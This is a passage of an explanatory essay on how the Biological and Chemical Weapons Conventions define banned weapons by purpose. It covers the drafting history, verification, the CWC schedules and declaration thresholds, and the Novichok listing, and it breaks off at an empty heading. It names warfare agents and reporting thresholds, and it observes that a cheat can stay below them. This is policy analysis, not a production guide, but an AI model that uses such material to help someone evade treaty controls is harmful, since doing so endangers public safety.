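# Banning weapons by purpose: the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions and the problem of verifying purpose

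## Why do the two conventions ban purposes and not a list of weapons?

In the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), most of the world's states have promised never to develop, make or keep biological and chemical weapons. Both treaties define these weapons by purpose rather than by a list. A germ, toxin or poisonous chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, industry or protection against attack, and in a kind and amount that fit that purpose. Diplomats and lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion, though neither treaty uses the name.

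### The weapons and their ingredients

*CBW and the Law of War* (1973), part of a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines a biological warfare agent as one that causes death or disease by multiplying inside a person, animal or plant. It defines a chemical warfare agent as one that harms by its direct toxic effect. Toxins, which both conventions cover, have features of both. They are poisons produced by living things, and they act like chemicals because they cannot reproduce, but making bacterial toxins takes almost the same equipment as growing germs. Chemists can synthesise other toxins. An earlier volume of the study, *The Prevention of CBW* (1971), gives hydrogen cyanide as an example of the overlap. It was a standard chemical agent in both world wars, industry uses it on a large scale, and it occurs naturally in some four hundred varieties of plant.

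Most of the ingredients of biological and chemical weapons are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and military uses. Doctors and vets need the organisms that a germ weapon would contain. Phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas, is an industrial raw material. Tear gas and herbicides have civilian uses even as finished, filled devices. Nerve gases are the main exception, since no civilian industry uses them, but their raw materials are ordinary goods. In 1971 American delegates calculated that one per cent of a year's American output of elemental phosphorus would be enough to make 10,000 tons of nerve agent, which would fill three million artillery rounds (SIPRI, *CB Disarmament Negotiations, 1920-1970*, 1971).

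### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

The first modern rules dealt with use, and one of them failed because it defined the weapon too narrowly. A declaration of the 1899 Hague Peace Conference banned the use of projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gases. In 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders in its trenches. *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons*, a teaching text from the European Union's non-proliferation consortium (EUNPDC), points out that this attack fell outside the declaration because it used no projectiles.

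The Geneva Protocol of June 1925 was broader, prohibiting the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and, at Poland's suggestion, of bacteriological methods. It came into force in February 1928. But states could still make and stockpile these weapons, and several reserved a right to retaliate in kind. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, describes the result as only a no-first-use agreement.

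The Protocol's wording was also ambiguous. The English text refers to "other" gases and the French to "similaires" (similar) ones, and governments disagreed over whether the Protocol covered gases that do not kill. The disagreement mattered in the 1960s, when American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The United States, which had not yet ratified the Protocol, held that it covered neither.

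By 1968 the British government had concluded that a ban on use would stay fragile as long as states could lawfully own the weapons, so it wanted a ban on production and possession.

### The drafters' problem

A ban on use can name an act, but a ban on possession has to specify what nobody may have, which is hard with dual-use materials. A list of forbidden substances would be clear enough for any customs officer to apply. However, it would miss every agent not yet discovered, and if it included phosgene, it would shut down part of the chemical industry. A ban on everything toxic or infectious would cover new agents but end vaccine research. According to SIPRI, absolute prohibition works only where a product has no civilian use, or where society gives up that use for the sake of disarmament.

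Some people at the time saw the weakness of lists. In the autumn of 1968, when the UN General Assembly was discussing a study of the effects of chemical and biological weapons, Malta wanted the study's contents specified. Hungary's delegate objected that proponents of chemical and germ warfare would welcome nothing more than a specification of weapons, because it would omit the secret ones and give their owners a free hand. He was talking about a study, but the same objection applies to a treaty. SIPRI came to a similar view on tear-gas weapons in 1971. Detailed descriptions would go out of date unless somebody kept revising them. General ones were "probably more satisfactory", though politicians and lawyers might stretch them.

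The 1947 peace treaties with Bulgaria, Finland, Hungary, Italy and Romania had already taken another approach. They limited those countries' "war material", a term that included toxic substances "intended for war purposes, or manufactured in excess of civilian requirements". This definition uses both purpose and quantity, as the later criterion does. SIPRI mentions the treaties in a footnote but does not connect them to the British proposals, so they may have been a model for those proposals or only an earlier answer to the same problem.

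### How the wording took shape

On 6 August 1968 Britain put a working paper to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva. It proposed to deal with germ weapons first and leave chemical ones for later, and it conceded that most of the relevant microbes had peaceful uses. The ban on production would therefore need careful wording, and the paper offered three versions:

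- a ban on producing agents on a scale that had no independent peaceful justification
- a ban on producing them for hostile purposes
- a ban on producing them in quantities incompatible with a promise never to wage germ warfare

The second version depends entirely on intention. The other two bring in quantity, which an outsider has at least some chance of measuring.

Britain's full draft treaty of 10 July 1969 extended the first version's restriction on quantities to cover types of agent as well. It forbade agents "of types and in quantities" that had no independent peaceful justification "for prophylactic or other purposes" (prophylactic means preventive, as vaccines are). Fred Mulley, the minister responsible, told Parliament that day that the draft would ban production and possession as well as use, according to *Chemical and Biological Warfare* in Hansard, the official record of debates.

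In 1970 the Netherlands made the sharpest objections to the formula, arguing that "independent" was confusing and that "peaceful" would mean different things to different governments. It proposed to exempt only agents required exclusively for prophylactic or protective purposes. Britain dropped "independent" but kept "peaceful", because the Dutch wording would not have exempted legitimate peaceful work unrelated to protection. "Peaceful" stayed in the treaty, and the Dutch worry that governments would interpret it differently was sound. Also in 1970, the United States had toxins added, on the ground that making bacterial toxins in any significant quantity needs facilities much like those for growing germs.

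A rival draft showed the problem with banning "weapons" without defining the word. The Soviet Union and eight co-sponsors proposed it in September 1969 to ban chemical and biological weapons together. Britain and the United States replied that the word might cover only filled munitions, in which case a state could lawfully keep unlimited agent in bulk. The United States added that some industrial chemicals could cause casualties on a battlefield straight from their commercial containers, without any munition. A year later the sponsors extended their ban to specially designed equipment and means of delivery, but still did not mention the agents themselves.

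Chemicals were harder to deal with than germs, and governments tried hardest to sort them by their properties. Sweden suggested in 1970 that a treaty could ban single-purpose agents such as nerve gases unconditionally, and ban chemicals with a legitimate use only conditionally, with states reporting what they made and stored. It drew up a tentative list for each group. In March 1971 it proposed the strictest controls for any chemical more toxic than one milligram per kilogram of body weight. The Netherlands worked out a general chemical formula to identify compounds likely to behave as nerve gases, for use with a threshold of half a milligram. Japan wanted to use a lethal-dose figure to decide which chemicals states must report. Britain objected that the Swedish scheme relied on reports nobody would check, and that over-production would be inspected only if a state first admitted exceeding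 the limit.

The purpose wording seems to have met surprisingly little resistance. Critics attacked the British draft for leaving out chemical weapons and for its weak verification provisions, but SIPRI, summing up the debate to the end of 1970, found that no delegation had raised specific objections to the provisions "as far as they went". The Dutch complaints make this a slight overstatement, but it suggests that the formula was adopted more because it was in the only detailed text on biological weapons than because delegations preferred it to a rival definition.

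The Soviet Union had insisted for years on one treaty for both kinds of weapon, but on 30 March 1971 it and its allies tabled a draft on biological weapons alone, which took over the substance of the British proposal. The test in this draft was whether agents were "designed for" preventing disease or for other peaceful purposes, while the test in the British text was whether they had a "justification". The final treaty uses "justification" and adds "protective" to the purposes. Choosing "justification" probably made later cases easier to judge, because a government can produce a justification for others to examine, while a design exists mainly in the mind of whoever made the stock. The British draft had also banned research aimed at producing the forbidden agents, but the agreed text left that out.

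SIPRI immediately recognized that either wording of the formula would lead to marginal infringements and allegations of infringement, because each allowed some production to continue. Less secrecy around biological research might reduce both problems.

The two superpowers submitted identical drafts on 5 August 1971. The non-aligned members of the Geneva committee declined to sponsor the final version, mainly because they wanted a firmer commitment on chemical weapons. The General Assembly still approved it that December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975.

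The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had promised to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, but those talks made little progress until the 1980s. An American draft in 1984 and the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq War helped revive them. Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, states began signing it in January 1993, and it came into force on 29 April 1997. It too defines the weapon by purpose, but it also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine what states must declare and open to inspection. This arrangement looks much like Sweden's idea of 1970, except that the lists are used for verification instead of for the ban.

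### Checking compliance

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps its treaty obligations. In 1968 Britain held that verification in the usual sense was impossible for biological or chemical weapons. Germs could be grown quickly and cheaply in makeshift premises, and nobody could inspect every laboratory. The British draft relied on complaints instead. If one state accused another of making banned agents, investigators would establish the types and quantities in production and report any justification the accused state gave. The UN Security Council and individual governments, not the investigators, would then judge the purpose of the production by deciding whether the justification was good enough.

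The Soviet side rejected routine international inspection on similar technical grounds. Its delegates argued that peaceful and military production were essentially the same process, and that a serious system would need "a controller in every pharmacy, drug store, garage" and anywhere else that might make a weapon. The United States insisted on inspection for chemical weapons, while admitting that it could not yet say what the inspectors should do, but was content with no inspection for biological weapons. The Americans reasoned that a germ attack takes days to show its effects, which makes germs useless for redressing a military imbalance and a poor means of retaliation. They concluded that a state could safely give them up even if a rival secretly kept some.

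SIPRI suspected that objections about verification often stood in for political obstacles, and it observed that the supposedly insoluble problems were solved or put aside once the powers had decided to do without germ weapons. This suspicion has some support, since the same governments accepted verification terms for germ weapons that they refused for chemical ones. But the American position was at least consistent, because undetected cheating matters less when the weapon has little military value. That argument depends on germ weapons staying as unattractive as they seemed in 1970.

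Only the Chemical Weapons Convention still has an inspectorate, which is part of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 metric tons of agent to the OPCW, which certified on 7 July 2023 that the last of the declared weapons had been destroyed. EUNPDC put the convention's membership at 193 states in April 2024.

The biological convention had 183 parties in January 2021, according to the international lawyer Tuzmukhamedov in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ...*. It has no inspectors. Its members hold a review conference about every five years, and since 1986 they have agreed to exchange information on subjects such as laboratories and defence programmes. A state that suspects another can consult it or complain to the Security Council. *1972 Convention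 on the Prohibition of Biological Weapons*, a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes the convention's only standing office, an Implementation Support Unit in Geneva dating from 2006, which helps states with national laws and paperwork. Tuzmukhamedov notes that the biological convention is barely half as long as Article VIII of the chemical convention, which sets up the OPCW.

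## How does a definition by purpose work, clause by clause?

The Biological Weapons Convention puts its ban and its definition in a single sentence, Article I, and leaves every term in that sentence undefined. The Chemical Weapons Convention puts the ban in Article I, where each state promises never to make, keep or use "chemical weapons", and a long definition of that phrase in Article II. Both texts contain the general purpose criterion, but in different words, and the difference affects what an accuser has to show and what a holder has to explain.

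### The biological text

Parties to the biological convention promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, otherwise acquire or retain certain things. The list omits use, although nobody meant to allow it. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention* explains a proposal by the Harvard Sussex Program, an academic group, to make biological and chemical weapons offences by individuals international crimes. It gives two reasons for reading a ban on use into the biological convention: nobody can use a weapon without first acquiring it, and the biological convention leaves the Geneva Protocol's ban on use intact.

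The ban also omits research. In a 1985 paper quoted in the commentary, Nicholas Sims observed that arms control treaties commonly ban development but not research, whether or not the distinction makes technological sense, because negotiators are limited by what they can verify. Walter Krutzsch and Ralf Trapp, writing on the chemical convention, take "develop" to mean preparing for production. They suggest distinguishing it from research by the equipment and methods used.

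The promise applies to "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production". The last few words cover toxins that chemists synthesise as well as those that bacteria make. On its own this would outlaw every hospital laboratory, so the rest of the clause confines the ban to agents whose types and quantities "have no justification" for preventing disease, for "protective" work or for any other "peaceful" purpose. A holder must be able to justify both the type and the quantity. A defence laboratory could probably justify a few grams of anthrax spores for testing detectors, but not a tonne. It would have more trouble justifying even a few grams of a strain altered to defeat the available vaccine, because that type of agent is suspicious in any amount.

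### The chemical text

Article II of the chemical convention starts with a much broader category, toxic chemicals. The official text, the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its "chemical action on life processes". The definition sets no minimum dose and no toxicity threshold of the kind Sweden proposed in 1971. Chlorine, ammonia, tear gas and many medicines all meet it. The blast of a bomb does not, because it injures without chemical action on life processes.

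Harm to plants does not count either. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), concludes that the definition excludes herbicides. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* adds that a herbicide could still be a chemical weapon if somebody deliberately used it to harm people or animals through its chemical action.

The definition also covers precursors, meaning any chemical reactant that takes part at any stage in making a toxic chemical. That would include the elemental phosphorus that worried American delegates in 1971 and a large part of the ordinary chemical trade.

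All of these substances are chemical weapons unless they meet two conditions. The substance must be intended for a purpose that the convention does not prohibit, and the types and quantities must be "consistent with such purposes". A substance that fails either condition is a chemical weapon even if it is in a storage tank and nobody has built a shell to put it in.

The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains why the drafters arranged the definition this way. They wanted to ban all toxic chemicals, "known and unknown, and future", in types and quantities that nobody could justify. A nerve agent invented next year is therefore a weapon from the first batch, without any amendment to the treaty, if the chemist who makes it has no permitted purpose for it. The same analysis predicted that most governments would look mainly at the schedules to decide what was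 a weapon, which is sensible for customs work but misreads Article II.

The convention contains no definition of a forbidden purpose. It has only an exclusive list of "purposes not prohibited", in four groups:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes
- protective purposes, meaning those directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
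- military purposes that have no connection with the use of chemical weapons and do not depend on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

The words "other peaceful purposes" make the civilian group open-ended, so a new industry can buy chemicals without a treaty amendment. The exemption for military purposes exists because armies also use poisonous substances for ordinary reasons. The U.S. government gives fuels, lubricants and cleaners as examples. Governments have quarrelled most over law enforcement, partly because the convention does not define it.

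The biological convention's list is shorter. It does not exempt law enforcement or military purposes other than protection, unless a government can justify its activity as "peaceful". Unlike the chemical convention, it also does not limit "protective" to work directly related to protection.

### Fitting the type and the amount to the purpose

The types and quantities test stops a government from naming a permitted purpose and then storing any chemical in any amount. The U.S. government illustrates the part about types with the example of recapturing escaped prisoners. This is law enforcement, a permitted purpose, but nerve gas is the wrong type of chemical for it.

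Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard scientist, and Justin Smith, a lawyer, gave a longer example in a statement printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996). They imagined a stockpile of 105mm howitzer shells loaded with a riot control agent such as tear gas, and compared it with each permitted purpose. No peaceful purpose seemed to require howitzer shells. Protection might justify a few, for training troops to operate among toxic chemicals, but not a stockpile. Every other military use they could think of would amount to using the gas as a method of warfare, and the police have no legitimate use for howitzers. They concluded that the stockpile would be a chemical weapon and that its owner would have to declare and destroy it.

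The example was part of an argument against some American officials, who denied that the definition covered riot control agents at all, but the method works for any toxic chemical. The example also shows that Chayes, Meselson and Smith understood "type" to include the form in which someone holds a chemical, so a gas that is unlawful in an artillery shell may be lawful in a police canister. This seems right, since otherwise a state could fill any number of shells with a chemical that its police use.

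Neither definition sets a quantity limit, although the chemical convention separately caps each state's total holdings of the most dangerous scheduled chemicals. A fixed limit in the definition would be easier to apply, but it would also tell a cheat how much he could safely keep. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention* similarly explains that its proposed crimes have no minimum scale because a minimum would create a "safe harbor" for anyone who deliberately stayed below it. But without a limit, each stock has to be compared with the holder's need, which the holder knows far more about than anyone else does.

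### Does the holder's intention matter, or only the justification?

As written, the biological test is objective and the chemical test is partly subjective. The biological test depends on whether the type and quantity of an agent have a peaceful justification, which outsiders can debate without knowing the holder's intentions. The chemical text uses the word "intended", which refers to what the holder means to do.

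NACWC describes the chemical definition as combining an intent element with an objective element, which guards against abuse of the first. A government can always claim good intentions, but it would find it harder to pass off four hundred tonnes of a poison as a laboratory sample.

A stock is lawful only if it meets both conditions. An unexplained excess therefore makes it a chemical weapon, even if its owner sincerely means no harm. But the owner of a reasonable amount may still intend to use it on people, so an investigator who can only weigh and count can sometimes establish a breach but never innocence.

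The biological wording raises the opposite difficulty. Suppose a government keeps ten grams of a germ, an amount a vaccine laboratory could readily justify, and plans to use it for an assassination. A literal reader might argue that Article I would not cover the stock, because that amount has a peaceful justification even if this government isn't relying on it.

The more convincing reading is that the justification must be genuine and the holder's own. Chayes, Meselson and Smith cite support for this in international law: the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives a treaty's words their ordinary meaning in the light of its object and purpose. The preamble to the biological convention gives its object as to "exclude completely the possibility" of agents and toxins being used as weapons. A reading that let assassins keep small stocks would defeat that object.

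Commentators have interpreted the two tests in similar ways. *CBW Criminalisation and Universal Jurisdiction*, a 2001 article in OPCW Synthesis, treated "hostile intent" as the criterion of both conventions. It objected to signs that somebody might propose an international crime limited to using biological weapons with "lethal intent", which would have exempted supposedly non-lethal germ weapons. The U.S. government explained the chemical test in terms of quantities that "cannot be justified", which is close to the biological wording. The difference between "intended" and "justification" probably affects where an argument starts more than it affects the final verdict.

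Article II of the chemical convention contains one purely objective test of a chemical's usefulness, in its definition of a chemical weapons production facility. Besides plants that make certain scheduled chemicals, the definition covers equipment for making any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has "no use, above 1 tonne per year" for permitted purposes in the country concerned. The test depends on how much of the chemical the country uses for those purposes, regardless of what the plant manager intends. Plants with a capacity below one tonne are exempt, as are plants where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product making up no more than 3 per cent of the total, provided they are subject to declaration and inspection. The drafters could use figures here because they were identifying buildings for destruction, whereas the definition of the weapon itself has to cover a single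 vial of a chemical as well as a warehouse full of it.

### Whose intention, and who has to explain?

Both conventions bind states, and a state's intention has to be inferred from the acts and plans of the people who work for it. Companies and private individuals are bound through national law. *1993 Chemical Weapons Convention*, a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, recommends that governments copy the convention's definition of chemical weapons into their own legislation, so that courts in different countries apply the same one.

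Whether a person is guilty of a crime is a separate question from whether the stock is a chemical weapon. Under the Harvard Sussex draft, a person would commit a crime only by acting "knowingly", and could plead a reasonable belief that the conduct was lawful. Obeying a superior would not by itself be a defence. A technician who unknowingly helped to make far too much of a precursor might therefore be innocent, but the precursor would still be a chemical weapon and the government would still have to get rid of it.

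Neither definition sets a burden or standard of proof. The structure of Article II suggests that the burden falls on the holder, because toxic chemicals are weapons unless the exception applies, and the holder relies on that exception. But a government can't reasonably be expected to justify every drum of bleach in the country unprompted. In practice, the duty to explain begins when somebody raises a doubt.

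The chemical convention then gives a state with doubts several ways to pursue them. Under Article IX, as NACWC summarises it, states must "make every effort to clarify and resolve" anything that may cause doubt about compliance. A state can ask the other government directly or go through the OPCW's Executive Council, which can have a group of experts examine the available information. If the answer is still unsatisfactory, the state can request a special session of the Council and then of the Conference, which includes all members. It can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site it suspects, without taking the other steps first.

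The biological convention lets states consult each other and complain to the Security Council, but it has no comparable sequence. This weakens a test based on justification, because a justification is only useful if somebody can require the holder to give one and then check it.

### Munitions and equipment

Both treaties apply a different test to weapons hardware, based on what it was designed to do. Article II of the chemical convention covers munitions and devices "specifically designed to cause death or other harm" by releasing toxic chemicals, and equipment "specifically designed for use directly in connection" with those munitions. The corresponding paragraph of the biological convention covers weapons, equipment and delivery systems "designed to use such agents or toxins" in war or for other hostile purposes.

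This clause makes no exception for reasonable quantities. A single shell designed to spread nerve agent is a chemical weapon, even when empty, because the definition applies to the parts "together or separately". The U.S. government gives empty spray tanks and canisters as examples. A state therefore cannot avoid the definition by storing its toxic chemicals and munitions in different places.

The 1971 negotiations suggested that design was a poor test for germs, but it works better for hardware. An engineer has to shape a shell's metal specifically to make it burst gently and spread a liquid, and another engineer can examine the result.

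The word "specifically" keeps ordinary military equipment outside the definition. The U.S. government reads "directly" in the clause on equipment as "solely". So the definition excludes aircraft and artillery that could deliver chemical weapons, and also munitions for spreading smoke, provided nobody specifically designed them to kill by releasing toxic chemicals. The OPCW's reading is broader. Its examples of chemical weapons include "items with peaceful civilian uses" when somebody uses them, or intends to use them, for chemical weapons purposes. That is correct for dual-use chemicals, but for dual-use hardware it goes further than the treaty's words, which depend on what somebody designed an object to do, not on what its present owner plans. The two readings differ on an unmodified crop-spraying tank held by someone planning an attack. The difference may not matter much, because the poison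 meant for the tank would be a chemical weapon on either reading.

### A worked example: chlorine

Chlorine is a good test because no list would settle whether it counts as a chemical weapon. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes it as an unscheduled chemical that industry uses very widely and attackers have recently used as a weapon. Suppose a town's waterworks uses two tonnes of it a month to disinfect drinking water and keeps four tonnes on site.

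Chlorine damages the lungs and can kill, so it is a toxic chemical. The four tonnes are therefore a chemical weapon unless the exception applies. The manager intends them for treating water, which is a peaceful purpose. The type fits that purpose, because waterworks commonly use chlorine and this stock is in cylinders that connect to the plant's dosing equipment. The quantity fits too, since two months' supply is a reasonable reserve against late deliveries. Both conditions hold, so the stock is lawful, even though an army could use the same gas as a weapon, as one did in 1915.

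Suppose the next shed holds forty empty barrels, each with tail fins, a fuse and a lifting ring, ready to be dropped from a helicopter. Forces in the Syrian civil war dropped chlorine in improvised devices of roughly this kind. The barrels need a separate analysis. A plain steel drum is a container, but somebody has rebuilt these as bombs, and it would be unreasonable to say that they have no design because they first held oil. They might still be ordinary explosive bombs, which the convention does not cover. That explanation fails if each barrel has a bracket that fits a chlorine cylinder and a charge just large enough to split the cylinder. The barrels are then devices specifically designed to harm through the toxic properties of a chemical, so each is a chemical weapon even though it has never held any gas.

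The plant still has the same four tonnes of chlorine in the same cylinders, and still needs them, so an inspector who compared the stock with the plant's consumption would find nothing wrong. But the intention may have changed. If somebody means to load those cylinders into the barrels, the cylinders are already chemical weapons. The barrels are only evidence of that plan, though. Perhaps a militia rented the shed and the waterworks staff knew nothing about it, in which case the barrels would be unlawful but the chlorine would not, at least until the militia took it. Or somebody may mean to divert only ten cylinders. On a natural reading, those ten are weapons and the rest are still for the town's water, though nobody could tell them apart by looking.

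In another version there are no barrels, but the waterworks has four hundred tonnes of chlorine instead of four. At two tonnes a month, this would last more than sixteen years. The manager may intend to use all of it for drinking water, which satisfies the condition about purpose but not the one about quantity. Without a better explanation, the stock is a chemical weapon, even though nobody has found a bomb, an order or a plan.

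There may well be a better explanation. The site might be a depot for a whole region, or the company might also sell chlorine to paper mills, which is a permitted industrial purpose. The stock should be compared with all the permitted purposes it actually serves, and the number of tonnes means little until someone has established what those are. If delivery records show that the chlorine goes to fifty other towns, four hundred tonnes is unremarkable. The wording leaves open whether an unexplained surplus makes the whole stock a weapon or only the surplus. Treating only the surplus as unlawful seems more sensible, because the town still needs chlorine to treat its drinking water.

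### A toxin with a medical use

Botulinum toxin is among the most poisonous substances known, and doctors inject it in minute doses to relax muscles. Because it is a toxin, both conventions apply to it. The chemical convention permits medical purposes, and medicine clearly counts as "peaceful" under the biological one. The OPCW notes that states may produce dual-use toxins in the quantities that legitimate activities require.

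For a hospital, the right type is a sterile, very dilute preparation in small vials. A dose contains a few billionths of a gram, so one gram of pure toxin would be enough for many millions of patients. A manufacturer might be able to account for a gram with its production and sales records, but a hospital pharmacy could not. If either held the toxin as a fine dry powder suited to spraying, it would have to explain the form as well as the amount. A spray tank built to disperse the powder would be a weapon under both treaties.

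The outcome could differ between the two conventions if a police force wanted the toxin to incapacitate suspects. Under the chemical convention, its government could at least claim the law enforcement exemption, but would then have to persuade others that such a lethal substance was a suitable type for that purpose. Under the biological convention, it would first have to argue that incapacitating people with a toxin is a peaceful purpose.

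## What do the schedules do if they do not define what is banned?

The chemical convention's three schedules identify the chemicals that states must report and open to inspection. The annex that contains them, which the OPCW reprints with notes as *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019), states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Chlorine and botulinum toxin, for example, are on none of the schedules, but either can be a chemical weapon. A defence laboratory may lawfully make a little sarin, a nerve gas, to test gas masks, even though sarin is on Schedule 1.

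Even specialists mistake the schedules for a list of banned chemicals. When states added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that follows these treaties closely, reported the news under the title *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* made the same mistake. So did a Canadian government statement, quoted in WorldECR's *Canada adds Salisbury attack chemicals to control list* (2020), which described Novichoks as joining a list of chemicals "banned by" the OPCW. If the schedules did define what is banned, Novichoks would have been legal weapons until they were added.

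### What puts a chemical on each schedule

The Annex on Chemicals has guidelines for placing a chemical, which weigh its danger against its ordinary uses.

Schedule 1 is for chemicals developed, made or used as weapons, and for others that pose a high risk, for instance because they closely resemble a listed agent or are the last ingredient needed to make one. They should have "little or no use" for permitted purposes. Sarin fits this description easily, but one of the nitrogen mustards fits less well because it is also one of the oldest cancer drugs.

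Schedule 2 lists toxic chemicals and precursors that pose a "significant risk" but industry does not make in large commercial quantities. A typical example is thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and dyes but which is also the immediate precursor of mustard gas.

Schedule 3 covers chemicals that have a history as weapons or pose some other risk, and that industry may make in bulk. Phosgene is in this schedule because plastics manufacturers use it in very large amounts.

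Armies used both phosgene and mustard gas in the First World War, but phosgene is in Schedule 3 and mustard gas is in Schedule 1 because industry uses far more phosgene. A chemical's schedule is therefore a poor guide to how poisonous it is. Hydrogen cyanide is deadly, but it is also in Schedule 3 because of its heavy industrial use. The drafters even exempted particular products, such as the insecticide fonofos, that would otherwise have belonged to a listed family of chemicals.

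A fourth category covers factories that make organic chemicals not listed on any schedule. The OPCW text defines these "discrete organic chemicals" as all compounds of carbon except its oxides, sulfides and metal carbonates, a definition that includes most drugs, solvents and pesticides. The worry is usually that a plant making one of these chemicals, such as a pesticide, has equipment and staff that could make something more dangerous, particularly if it already works with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are common in chemical warfare agents. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt. Chlorine plants are also outside this category because chlorine contains no carbon.

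### The thresholds

The convention's Verification Annex, which contains the inspection rules, sets the amounts at which states' duties begin. The figures below are for one site in one year.

| Category | Example | The state must declare the site above | Routine inspection is possible above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Any amount, except in research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratories making under 100 g in total | Any declared site |
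| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | PFIB, a by-product of making non-stick plastics | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: precursors | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Many pesticides | 30 tonnes of one chemical | 200 tonnes of one chemical |
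| Other unscheduled organic chemicals | Acetone | 200 tonnes in total | 200 tonnes in total |

The amounts for Schedule 2 include what a site produces, processes or consumes, while those for the other categories include only what it produces.

A state may also hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, and acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, and not for the industrial and agricultural purposes allowed for other chemicals. Listing a chemical on Schedule 1 therefore narrows what a state may lawfully do with it but does not ban it, so the misreading of the schedules as a list of banned chemicals is partly right in this case. Listing a chemical on Schedule 2 or 3 does not change its permitted purposes.

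The tiers depend on quantity and commercial use because these determine how useful a report is. Almost no one needs a kilogram of sarin, so a declaration of that amount deserves attention. Phosgene is widely used to make plastics, and if every user of a kilogram had to report it, the OPCW would receive a huge number of reports about ordinary manufacturing. High thresholds for common chemicals reduce paperwork for industry and let inspectors concentrate on sites that could make enough to supply an army.

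The drawback of reporting thresholds is that small amounts go unreported. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, a study by a former OPCW policy officer, recalls that the negotiators of the 1980s mainly wanted to restrain war between states. An assassin needs only a few drops of agent, far less than the tonnes an army needs. Any published threshold also helps a cheat stay just below it, including the thresholds that some governments apply to large AI models. But the Chemical Weapons Convention limits the damage because its general purpose criterion applies to any amount.

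### The Novichok case

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok agents from the 1970s at a research centre in Shikhany. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, explain that Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but did not try to have them listed, for fear of exposing intelligence sources and advertising a new class of nerve agent. When the convention opened for signature in 1993, Schedule 1 did not list Novichoks, but the general purpose criterion banned them as weapons from the start.

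On 4 March 2018 somebody used an unlisted agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. That June a couple in nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle. Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists from it, fell ill within 15 minutes and died nine days later. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement and, by Kelle's account, called the accusations unfounded. Russia did not claim that the agent was lawful because it was unlisted.

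There had been no early warning. Some members of the Novichok group already fell under a broad Schedule 2 entry for phosphorus compounds, but the agent reportedly used in Salisbury did not. The reporting rules treated it as an ordinary organic chemical containing phosphorus and fluorine, so a plant making less than thirty tonnes a year for a supposedly peaceful purpose would have had nothing to declare. The OPCW also lacked information. Its Scientific Advisory Board looked into the rumours in 2011 and again in 2018, and found published structures that contradicted one another and no verifiable data on toxicity, treatment or detection.

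Listing the agents changed this on 7 June 2020. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) set out the new duties:

- A state already working with the chemicals at an undeclared site had to declare it by 2 October 2020, and inspectors would visit as soon as possible afterwards.
- A state planning a new site has to declare it at least 180 days before work starts, and agree inspection arrangements with the OPCW.
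- Every year, each state with such a site reports what it did with the chemicals and what it plans to do next.
- States must notify the OPCW when they transfer any of the chemicals to one another.

The OPCW also began adding the chemicals to its reference database, which helps laboratories recognise them in samples. Governments changed their rules to match. In Australia, according to DFAT's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*, officials found no company with any past or present interest in the chemicals, so the change cost industry nothing.

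The schedules probably help most by making violations easier to prove. Before Novichok agents were added in June 2020, inspectors who found a laboratory making half a kilogram of one would have had to establish what it was for. Now they can check whether the state declared it. If not, the state has broken a rule whatever its intentions were.

Some gaps remained. A laboratory can still make up to 100 grams a year for research or medicine without declaring it, a large amount for a nerve agent. Costanzi and Koblentz also point out that a state did not have to declare sites it had already dismantled. Russia had announced the demolition of the Shikhany centre in April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation. But the loophole for dismantled sites applies only to the duties that came with listing. Article III of the convention requires states to declare any place used since 1946 primarily to develop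 chemical weapons, whether or not the chemicals are on a schedule. Britain presumably relied on that older duty in 2018 when it complained that Russia had failed for years to declare its development programmes.

After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020, the OPCW found a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not on any schedule. That April, Costanzi and Koblentz had warned that the amendment left out a related family of Novichok agents and urged states to add it.

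### How states amend the schedules, and why they are late

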